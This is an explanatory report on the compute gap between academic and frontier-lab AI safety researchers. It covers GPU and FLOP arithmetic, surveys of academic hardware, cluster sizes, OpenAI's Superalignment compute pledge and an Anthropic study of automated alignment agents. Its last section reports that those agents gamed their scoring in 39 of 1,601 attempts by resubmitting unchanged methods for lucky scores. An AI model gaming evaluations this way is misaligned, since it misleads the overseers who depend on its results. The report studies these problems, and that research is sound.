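# The compute gap between academic and frontier-lab AI safety researchers

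## What is compute, and who is being compared?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems can fail or cause harm, and how to prevent this. Much of it involves experiments in which researchers run models, retrain them, look inside them and measure what happens. These experiments require compute, the processing power available for training, running and studying AI models. Some safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The compute gap is the difference between the compute these researchers have and the far smaller amount available to most safety researchers at universities, nonprofits and public institutes.

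The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that "compute" can mean either chips or a measure of the calculations they perform. Researchers count chip time in GPU-hours and calculations in FLOP. They can also run out of memory, which neither unit measures.

### Chips, nodes and GPU-hours

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which GPUs also do well. The H100, a data-centre GPU made by NVIDIA, is a common unit for comparing compute, although labs have since bought faster chips. NVIDIA lists 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory per H100 and servers that hold four or eight H100s.

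Each such server is called a node. GPUs within a node exchange data quickly, at up to 900 GB a second for the H100. Traffic between nodes is slower. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on one of the better networks in the industry, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its speed as 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second. A large job has to run on many nodes together, so without a fast network the GPUs can only be used for smaller jobs.

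A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, and most compute grants are given in this unit. Eight GPUs running for a day make 192 GPU-hours. The unit doesn't account for the type of chip. At peak speed, an A100 does about a third as much arithmetic in an hour as its successor, the H100.

### What the stages of a model's life demand

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pre-training runs the model on an enormous body of text, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token better. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A company might fine-tune a model to follow instructions, and a safety researcher might fine-tune one to lie in certain situations to test a lie detector. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, without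 changing its parameters.

Pre-training, fine-tuning and inference differ greatly in cost. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a mid-sized language model, gives a total of about 250,000 A100 GPU-hours, of which pre-training took roughly 235,000 and the final stages, including fine-tuning, about 4,000. At the developers' assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, pre-training cost about €470,000 and the final stages about €8,000. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes pre-training as a large expense incurred once per model generation, and inference as a running cost that recurs with every use, billions of times over a model's life. Inference is cheap for a researcher who needs a few thousand answers, but it may be the largest item in the budget for one who needs millions of long ones.

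These proportions explain why most outside researchers start from a model that someone else has pre-trained. If the model is open-weight, like Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, anyone can download its parameters and run, modify or inspect it. The balance has shifted somewhat at the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after pre-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

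### The arithmetic limit

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The standard estimate for the cost of training, which EleutherAI's *transformer math* sets out, is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model first processes the token by multiplying by each parameter and adding the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Inference needs only the first step, so it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and training reinforces the good ones, takes more compute per token than ordinary training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026)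 counts 10 operations per parameter for each token: 2 for generating the attempt, 2 for comparing it with a reference copy of the model, and 6 for the training itself.

From here on, we convert FLOP to GPU-hours by assuming that an H100-class chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak. One GPU-hour is then 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. (Twenty tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute.) At 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, that is about 83 GPU-hours, which an eight-GPU node finishes overnight. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same rate, that is 26 million GPU-hours, or a little over two months on 16,000 H100s and about 375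 years on the eight-GPU node.

The 40% is in line with what Meta's engineers achieved. After a great deal of tuning, they reached 380 to 430 teraFLOP a second on each chip (a teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP), or 38–43% of the chip's peak of 989 in the number format that most training uses. NVIDIA's page lists 1,979 for that format, but this figure assumes a special mode that skips half of the multiplications.

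Outside teams often do worse. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports training small Turkish legal models at about 19–21% of peak on H100s at MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona, and the EngGPT2 developers averaged 21% on their A100s. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed training runs on typical academic hardware and found that, with default settings, training took six times as long as the manufacturer's peak speed implied. Choosing settings carefully recovered much of that loss, making training 4.3 times faster on average. Still, 40% is optimistic for a small team without specialist engineers, which could easily need twice the GPU-hours that figure implies.

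### The memory limit

By the formula, fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP, or less than 20 minutes on one H100. But with ordinary methods, one H100 cannot run the job because it does not fit in memory.

At 16-bit precision, the usual format, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the weights of this model fill 14 GB. Running it takes only slightly more; EleutherAI's rule is to add up to 20%. Training has to keep much more in memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, gave the accounting for Adam, the most widely used optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter at each step):

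- 2 bytes for the parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which it should change
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, eight times what the weights alone take up. The training totals below come from Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs. The last column divides them by the 80 GB of memory on an H100.

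| Parameters | Weights at 16-bit | Training with Adam | H100s needed to hold the training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 112 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 6,480 GB | 81 |

These are minimum figures, because training also stores the intermediate results of each layer. For long texts or large batches, those results can take more memory than everything else.

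Training for longer can make up for slow computation, up to a point, but not for too little memory. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from their measurements that one A100 would need 72 days to train Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and that four would need 18. No single GPU they tested could train the 6.9-billion-parameter version, whatever memory-saving method they tried, but two A100s could in 488 days.

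Researchers can get around the memory limit in several ways. Rajbhandari and colleagues split the training state across many GPUs, so each holds only part of it, but the GPUs must exchange more data. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compresses the training state from 16 bytes per parameter to 7, or to 5 with an additional technique. That would reduce the 7-billion-parameter model to 49 or 35 GB, which fits on one H100. Researchers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on instead. None of these methods helps much with the largest open-weight models. Running a 405-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, without training it, already takes more than the 640 GB in a node of eight H100s, so the researcher needs a second node with a good link to the first, or has to store the weights at lower precision.

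Many recent large models make the mismatch worse because they use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters process each token. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but memory must still hold all the parameters.

### Who stands on each side

This report compares safety teams inside frontier labs with outside researchers, who include university groups, nonprofits, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. Much of the available data compares different groups. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compares academia with industry across all of machine learning, using data that stop in 2022. Industry in that sense includes many people who do no safety work, and a lab's safety team has to share the lab's chips with everyone who trains and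 serves its products. The size of a company's cluster is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how much compute its safety researchers can use.

The outside group is just as mixed. A doctoral student typically depends on whatever machines the university has bought. A nonprofit with a large philanthropic grant can rent GPUs commercially and hire engineers to keep a big job running. Besiroglu and colleagues count such engineers among the things academic groups lack. The nonprofit may also have an arrangement with a lab to test models before release, as the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research have had. Such a nonprofit can work more like a small industrial team than a university group, and averages over "outside researchers" hide this difference.

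### Owning GPUs, using them, and reaching a model

Access to compute depends on more than how many GPUs a university owns. A university can have a respectable number while none of its researchers can use eight of them for one experiment this week. One academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey reported waiting two to three days for a GPU, and another said waits grew much longer before conference deadlines. Some had several nodes with no connection between them, which in practice limited them to models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Renting would solve these problems for anyone who could pay, but it is more expensive than buying. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of an eight-GPU A100 machine at under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon's cloud for five years.

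Access to a particular model is a separate issue from compute. The leading American labs keep their best models closed, which means outsiders can send questions and read answers but cannot get the weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), any further access is at the developer's discretion. Outsiders rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch, and only a few bodies, including AISI and its American counterpart, have had deeper access, such as versions of a model with reduced safety training or permission to fine-tune it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside evaluators usually get too little technical information and time.

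Researchers outside a lab cannot inspect the internal activity of its closed models, however many GPUs they have, but they can query those models through paid access without any GPUs of their own. Compute matters most for work on open-weight models, where researchers can get the weights for free but must supply the GPU-hours to use them.

### Why the gap matters for safety

Corporate ownership of the largest computers is a greater concern in safety research than in most fields of computing, because part of safety research's job is to check what those companies claim about their own products. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics suit this work because they are independent of the firms and benefit from publishing flaws, whereas a company that does so risks its reputation and may reveal trade secrets. Their evidence on openness is consistent with this argument, but limited. In 94 papers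 from a leading machine-learning conference that presented new models, all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, compared with a fitted rate of about 49% for all-industry teams.

Independent groups can also correct honest mistakes. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its success largely to one feature of its training, and it took three years for more controlled experiments to show that they had given this feature too much credit. A safety technique that works for a different reason than its inventors believe could fail when someone relies on it, and discovering the mistake requires enough compute to rerun the training.

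Besiroglu and colleagues argue that companies will tend to underfund research into how large models work inside and how they fail, as well as riskier ideas with no product in sight. They grant that companies have reasons to look for faults, since a more reliable model sells better, and can watch how their systems behave among millions of users, which no university can. But they doubt that the incentive is strong enough, because customers and regulators find the risks hard to judge, harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and companies profit from being first to market. They therefore want public compute to go to the underfunded work first. They also ask for structured access to closed models and for third-party audits, which more GPUs would not provide.

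## How large is the gap in GPUs?

The gap is about 5 to 1 or about 25,000 to 1, depending on the comparison. The smaller ratio compares the hardware used for industry and academic papers at a 2021 conference. The larger compares the cluster on which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was training a model in 2024 with the four GPUs an academic could typically use for an experiment that year.

Researchers have written about a "compute divide" since at least 2020, when Ahmed and Wahed used the phrase in the subtitle of *The De-democratization of AI*. They have since measured it by surveying academics, collecting hardware details from published papers, and counting the chips in large clusters. None of the surveys specifically sampled safety researchers, so their figures cover AI researchers in general or those who work on language.

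### What academics say they can use

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about their hardware to choose realistic machines for timing training runs. They circulated the survey for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The researchers asked what one person or project could use, which matters more for planning an experiment than what a department owns.

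A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common models were the RTX 3090 (a desktop card with 24 GB of memory), the A6000 (a workstation card with 48 GB) and the 80 GB A100. Only 10% had any access to H100s. For 41%, the institution's cluster could not run a single job across more than one machine. Few could rent GPUs instead, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

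Sixty-six percent of respondents rated their access to GPUs at 3 or lower on a five-point scale. This group ranges from people who could hardly work to those who chose 3, which meant they could run many, but not all, of the experiments they wanted to.

The survey had only fifty respondents, all volunteers, so it is weak evidence about academia as a whole. Even for a random sample of that size, the 66% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and people frustrated with their GPUs were probably more likely to respond. Respondents' resources also varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was expecting 10,000 H100s to be shared by all the country's universities. The survey is more than two years old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relies on it for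 its figures on the compute academics have.

An earlier and larger survey found that access to GPUs was already uneven. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports on a questionnaire sent in July 2021 to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for language-processing research. Of the 312 people who replied, 229 gave a number of GPUs, and about 62% of those had fewer than eight. The worst-equipped 87.8% had 9.7% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs, or about five each. The 15 people with more than 100 GPUs each had 85.6% of the total, or about 640 each.

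A lack of compute had prevented 57.4% of the respondents from running an experiment important to one of their projects at some point in the previous year. Another 36.2% had not had this problem.

Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry researchers in general had significantly more GPUs than academics. Researchers at large companies reported more than the other groups, but the numbers varied so much within each group that no difference between two groups was statistically significant. The comparison between large companies and academic group leaders had a p-value of 0.083, above the threshold of 0.005, which was strict because there were ten comparisons. This is weak evidence of parity. Only about a quarter of the respondents worked in industry, and a few respondents had thousands of GPUs, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

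The result is better evidence that "industry" is too broad a category. Researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts in the survey, yet they had the least trouble running their experiments. Perhaps they had chosen work that suited their machines. The survey also predates ChatGPT by 16 months, and the largest companies began buying GPUs on a much larger scale after ChatGPT's release.

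*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) is the newest survey of this kind. (A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.) The researchers surveyed 229 first authors and compared their answers with data from papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs in each of the three years, so the typical count hardly changed while the models under study grew.

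Hao and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and social media, and academic first authors outnumbered industry ones by more than seven to one, so their survey is better evidence about academics than about the gap. Its median of four GPUs matches what Khandelwal and colleagues found with a different method, so four is a reasonable figure for a typical academic project up to 2024.

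### What published papers list

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware in 2021 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so their results don't depend on who answers a survey. On average, the hardware in papers with an industry author had about five times the peak speed of that in papers without one. Around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

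The fivefold figure has several weaknesses. The chart's caption gives a sample of 2,333 papers, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, and the team could work out the training compute for only 109 of those. A paper counted as industry if it had any industry co-author, so a paper by an academic who used a company's machines through a collaborator there would count as industry. A few very large set-ups can also raise an average substantially.

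Hao and colleagues found a smaller difference in their later sample. The number of GPUs per paper did not clearly differ between academia and industry, but industry dominated the top of the range when they measured total speed. One would expect this if most researchers on both sides run modest experiments and a minority in industry have many of the fastest chips.

The most recent evidence comes from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract hardware details from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study first checked the extraction against 400 hand-labelled papers. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, 36% used one or two, about half used three to eight, which fit in a single node, and only 12% used nine or more.

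GPUs became much faster, so comparisons also need to account for the type of chip. For each paper, Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest set-up by the peak speed of each. The median rose from about 91 teraFLOP a second in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, which is the peak speed of four A100s or about 1.3 H100s. Papers with industry authors had higher medians, and the difference remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for year, conference and topic.

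Papers often omit hardware details, and the GPU counts they do give tend to be too low. Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues studied gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues compared the published GPU count with the author's own count for 140 papers. The author's count was higher in 46% of them and lower in 15%. Several authors explained that they had run experiments that weren't included in the paper. Chen and colleagues' measure also leaves out running time, so a four-GPU job that ran for an hour counts the same as one that ran for two months.

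A bigger problem for measuring the gap is that researchers choose projects that fit the compute they have. A paper by an academic with four GPUs won't show what they would have done with 400. Besiroglu and colleagues found signs of this in the 25 machine-learning subfields with the most publications. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related words in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of its papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. Counting words such as "GPU" and "billion" is a crude way to measure compute, and the pattern could have other causes, but it fits with academics leaving compute-heavy topics to companies. Companies also publish little about their largest training runs. Both habits make the gap between published papers smaller than the gap in what each side could do.

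None of these sources gives a separate figure for safety research. The closest is Hao and colleagues' security category, which covers attacks on models, defences against them and privacy. Its papers had a lower median number of GPUs than papers on other topics, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents used GPUs to analyse models, which overlaps with interpretability research in AI safety. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues' *Resource Democratization* also surveyed AI researchers in general. A doctoral student in AI safety probably has much the same machines as other doctoral students in the same department. The figures are much less informative about safety nonprofits, which don't depend on a university's cluster.

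### The largest clusters

A university's biggest cluster limits what any of its researchers could do, even if few of them ever get to use all of it. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists three of the largest university purchases of 2023 and 2024: 384 H100s at Harvard, 600 at the University of Texas at Austin and 300 at Princeton. These purchases put the three among the best-equipped universities in the world.

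In the week of Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000 H100s. According to Stanford HAI, Microsoft planned to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024, and xAI was training its latest Grok model on a cluster of 100,000. Meta's and Microsoft's figures cover whole companies, whose chips sit in many buildings and mostly serve customers. Only xAI's figure describes a single cluster that can work on one job, as a university's can. That cluster had about 170 times as many GPUs as the one in Austin.

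Universities have bought more GPUs since. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers high-performance computing at more than 50 American institutions. Texas A&M was spending $45 million on a cluster of 760 H100-generation GPUs, the largest purchase of recent GPUs for a single campus in the survey. The University of Florida has more GPUs, 1,120, but they are A100s, with the combined peak speed of about 350 H100s. xAI's 100,000 GPUs are about 130 times as many as in Texas A&M's cluster.

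Shared facilities can be much larger. The Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, which Harvard, MIT, Yale and other universities own jointly, houses tens of thousands of GPUs, according to Shu and colleagues. But each member runs its own part of the centre, so the GPUs are split among separate clusters. The National Science Foundation planned to install a supercomputer called Horizon in Austin in 2026, with a projected speed of more than 4 exaFLOP a second on AI work (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, Horizon would match about 4,000 H100s, or one twenty-fifth of xAI's cluster. Researchers from across the country will compete for time on it.

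All these ratios compare newer university machines with a company cluster from 2024. xAI and its competitors have kept building since then, so the ratios in late 2026 are higher.

### How fast each side is growing

Shu and colleagues estimate that computing capacity grew between 2020 and 2025 by 17.8% a year at American universities, about 43% at national laboratories and about 78% in industry. At those rates, university capacity doubles roughly every four years and industry capacity every 14 months. Over the five years, the ratio of industry capacity to university capacity would have grown about eightfold.

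The estimates are doubtful because Shu and colleagues give no method for them, and some of their other numbers imply growth well above 43% a year. They write that the leading national machines doubled in speed about every 18 months, which is 59% a year. They also write that the fastest one went from 0.20 exaFLOP a second in 2020 to 1.74 in 2024, which is 72% a year.

They also mix types of arithmetic. Their speeds for national machines come from Linpack, a standard test that uses 64-bit numbers, but the industrial systems they cite as examples of growth are rated on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which are much faster to process. NVIDIA's Eos supercomputer appears in their study both ways, at 18.4 exaFLOP a second in 8-bit arithmetic and 0.12 on Linpack, a difference of about 150 times. Industry probably grew faster than universities, but the eightfold figure isn't usable evidence of that.

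Shu and colleagues count eight university-owned systems in the June 2025 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by Linpack speed. Those eight make up 1.6% of the entries, and the paper attributes 54% of the list's total speed to commercial systems. The 54% figure probably understates companies' share of the compute that matters for AI. xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s is missing from the paper's table of the list's 20 fastest machines, although it would easily rank among them.

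What academics can use may have improved faster than the 17.8% suggests. Chen and colleagues found that the median paper's hardware rose from 91 to 1,248 teraFLOP a second, or about 69% a year. Some of those papers come from companies, and far more authors described their hardware in 2025 than in 2020, so the figure is an imperfect measure of academic growth. But Shu and colleagues' study covers only systems with at least 100 GPUs or a comparable speed, so it often leaves out the machines that many academics use, which their own group or department bought.

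Even growth of 69% a year is slow compared with the frontier. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the compute used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months, growing more than fivefold each year. Some of that growth comes from companies training for longer as well as adding chips, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for longer training to explain all of it.

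The compute gap affects who builds large models. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable machine-learning models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, industry-only teams built around 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. Most of academia's other work on large models was done with companies, in collaborations that had produced about 20% of large-scale models since 2012.

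More recent counts cover all notable models, not just the most compute-intensive quarter, and still include almost none from academia. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such models, identified none from academia. BCG, a consultancy, puts industry's share at more than 90%, citing Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*.

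These shares measure the gap less directly than GPU counts do, since building a large model also takes engineers, data and a reason to build it. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies want small improvements in areas that academics may consider well explored. A university with 100,000 GPUs might still choose not to build a chatbot, but academic researchers don't currently have that choice.

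### Why the ratios differ so much

The table lists the main comparisons. Its figures for GPUs per researcher come from Stanford HAI, which states that academics with access to compute typically have one to eight GPUs, while industry researchers may have thousands. The table counts "thousands" as at least 2,000.

| What is compared | Industry | Academia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the average NeurIPS paper, 2021 | – | – | about 5, by peak speed |
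| Largest single cluster, 2024 | 100,000 H100s (xAI) | 600 H100s (UT Austin) | about 170 |
| GPUs per researcher, 2024 | 2,000 or more, for some | 1 to 8 | 250 or more |
| GPUs for one experiment, 2024 | 100,000 H100s (xAI) | 4, of various types | about 25,000 |

The ratio of 170 compares the xAI cluster with all 600 H100s in Austin, while the ratio of 25,000 compares it with four GPUs. The second ratio is about 150 times larger because universities divide their clusters among many people, and the 600 H100s could support 150 projects using four each. A company can instead give nearly all of a cluster to one training run for weeks or months.

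A university could do that too. If the one in Austin gave a single project all 600 of its GPUs for four weeks, the project would have about 400,000 GPU-hours. At 40% of peak speed, this is about enough to pre-train a model with 70 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, far beyond anything in the surveys. A team without specialist engineers might need eight weeks. Nobody else on campus could use the cluster during that time, which is a good reason why universities rarely allow this. So part of the gap for a single experiment comes from how universities share their GPUs. They could reduce that part without buying more GPUs, but the ratio of 170 would remain.

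The two ratios at the ends of the table also differ because they compare different groups. The fivefold ratio compares averages across published papers, most of which describe modest experiments whether they come from universities or companies. The 25,000-fold ratio compares the very top of industry with the middle of academia. The median paper in the field uses four GPUs and the mean is 46, so the choice between median and mean alone can change the answer about tenfold.

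GPU counts also leave out time and chip speed, and both widen the gap. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs at once, 4,000 times as many as an academic with four. The training took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to the model card, which is about 46,000 times the 672 GPU-hours the academic gets from running four GPUs for a week. If the academic's GPUs are A100s, which are slower than H100s, Meta used over 100,000 times as much computation.

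The figure for GPUs per researcher is the least certain in the table. Stanford HAI's "thousands" is the number that some people in industry may have, not the number that most of them have, and Lee and colleagues' 2021 survey included industry researchers with no more GPUs than an academic. The 25,000-fold ratio is likewise calculated as if one experiment used all of xAI's cluster. A company researcher with 1% of that cluster would have 1,000 GPUs, or 250 times as many as the typical academic.

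## How much of a frontier lab's compute reaches its safety researchers?

No frontier lab publishes how much of its compute goes to its safety researchers. Outsiders have estimated how labs divide their compute between research and serving users, but safety's share of the research compute is much less clear, and most of the evidence concerns one team at OpenAI.

### Research compared with serving users

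Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, including model training. Inference cost another $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, so R&D took nearly three-quarters of the total. The same reports give $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research compute cost spread over several years, which would make the R&D share 69%.

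Epoch AI counts Anthropic's reported $4.1 billion of training costs in 2025 as R&D compute. It estimates that inference for customers cost another $2.7 billion, based on projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. R&D would then be about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending, or more if some of the $2.7 billion paid for things other than compute.

Only a small part of a company's R&D compute goes into the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI explains that frontier companies have many plausible ideas and must spend heavily on experiments to learn which ones work at scale. Safety experiments come out of the same R&D budget, and Epoch's estimates don't separate them from other experiments.

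The R&D share may be falling. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. OpenAI's projected R&D compute for that year was about $9 billion, a little over half. This estimate relies on a projection and a rounded multiple, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

Google and Meta are harder to assess because they also use their chips for cloud customers and other internal work. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether their frontier labs use even half of the companies' compute.

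### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which becomes a smaller share of its total as the company grows. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI's compute spending has recently tripled each year. If the company's compute had also tripled every year since the pledge, 20% of the original amount would have been under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. These shares would be a quarter as large if the 20% was spread evenly over the four years instead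 of being provided in full every year.

The team didn't know which of these OpenAI meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2024), quotes a source who said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

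According to these sources, the team's compute came from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra GPUs between budget meetings, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute had prevented the team's more ambitious projects.

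Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike had already written under his own name, after resigning in May 2024, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about the cause. Most said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then lost his influence in the company. Another said that the team had had trouble from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 after Sutskever and Leike left. The company didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

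In July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company said it would continue to uphold the 20% promise over multiple years. OpenAI added that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company, rather than one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV reproduced, describing a commitment of at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither the letter nor the post gave the amount of compute OpenAI had provided so far.

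The original announcement supports part of this defence. It called the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" but said the company expected many teams to contribute, so refusing the team's requests didn't by itself break the promise. However, the 20% was for aligning superintelligent systems, and the announcement described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to that effort, so a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company" is broader and much easier to meet.

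According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team actually received around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. This agrees with Fortune's account, though some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

### What 1% of a cluster would provide

Even a share that small can be large by academic standards. As an illustration, take a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, of which a lab gives 1% to safety research:

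200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 GPUs.

Two thousand GPUs is 250 to 2,000 times the one to eight that an academic typically has, and more than three times the number in the University of Texas at Austin's whole H100 cluster. Over a year, they provide about 17.5 million GPU-hours, more than half of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

The advantage per person depends on how many people share the GPUs. A team of 25 would have 80 each, 20 times the four that a typical academic project uses. If 250 people shared them, each would have eight, no more than a well-equipped academic has. But they could still pool their GPUs for a large experiment, which academics can rarely do.

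A safety team at a lab can therefore have far more compute than any university group and still not have enough. Superalignment's research was meant to apply to the company's most capable models, and experiments on those models take a lot of compute. Its members also competed for GPUs with colleagues who had many more.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers used

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, gives unusually detailed information about the compute behind a lab's safety experiments. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, trying to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The study followed Anthropic's *Automated Alignment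 Researchers* (April 2026), in which agents looked for ways to use weak models to supervise stronger ones.

Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained an open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The agents could read one another's results, but they weren't allowed to train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

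On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Each behaviour's score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large.

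The study compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven behaviours for which the researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and because their result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. All ten behaviours already had benchmarks, which many harder alignment problems lack.

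The main experiment needed little compute. Training 1,601 methods at half an hour each takes about 800 GPU-hours, which an eight-GPU node can supply in just over four days. Testing the trained models takes more time. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 per behaviour, or less than $10,000 for all ten. A well-equipped university group could afford this, and Anthropic has released the code.

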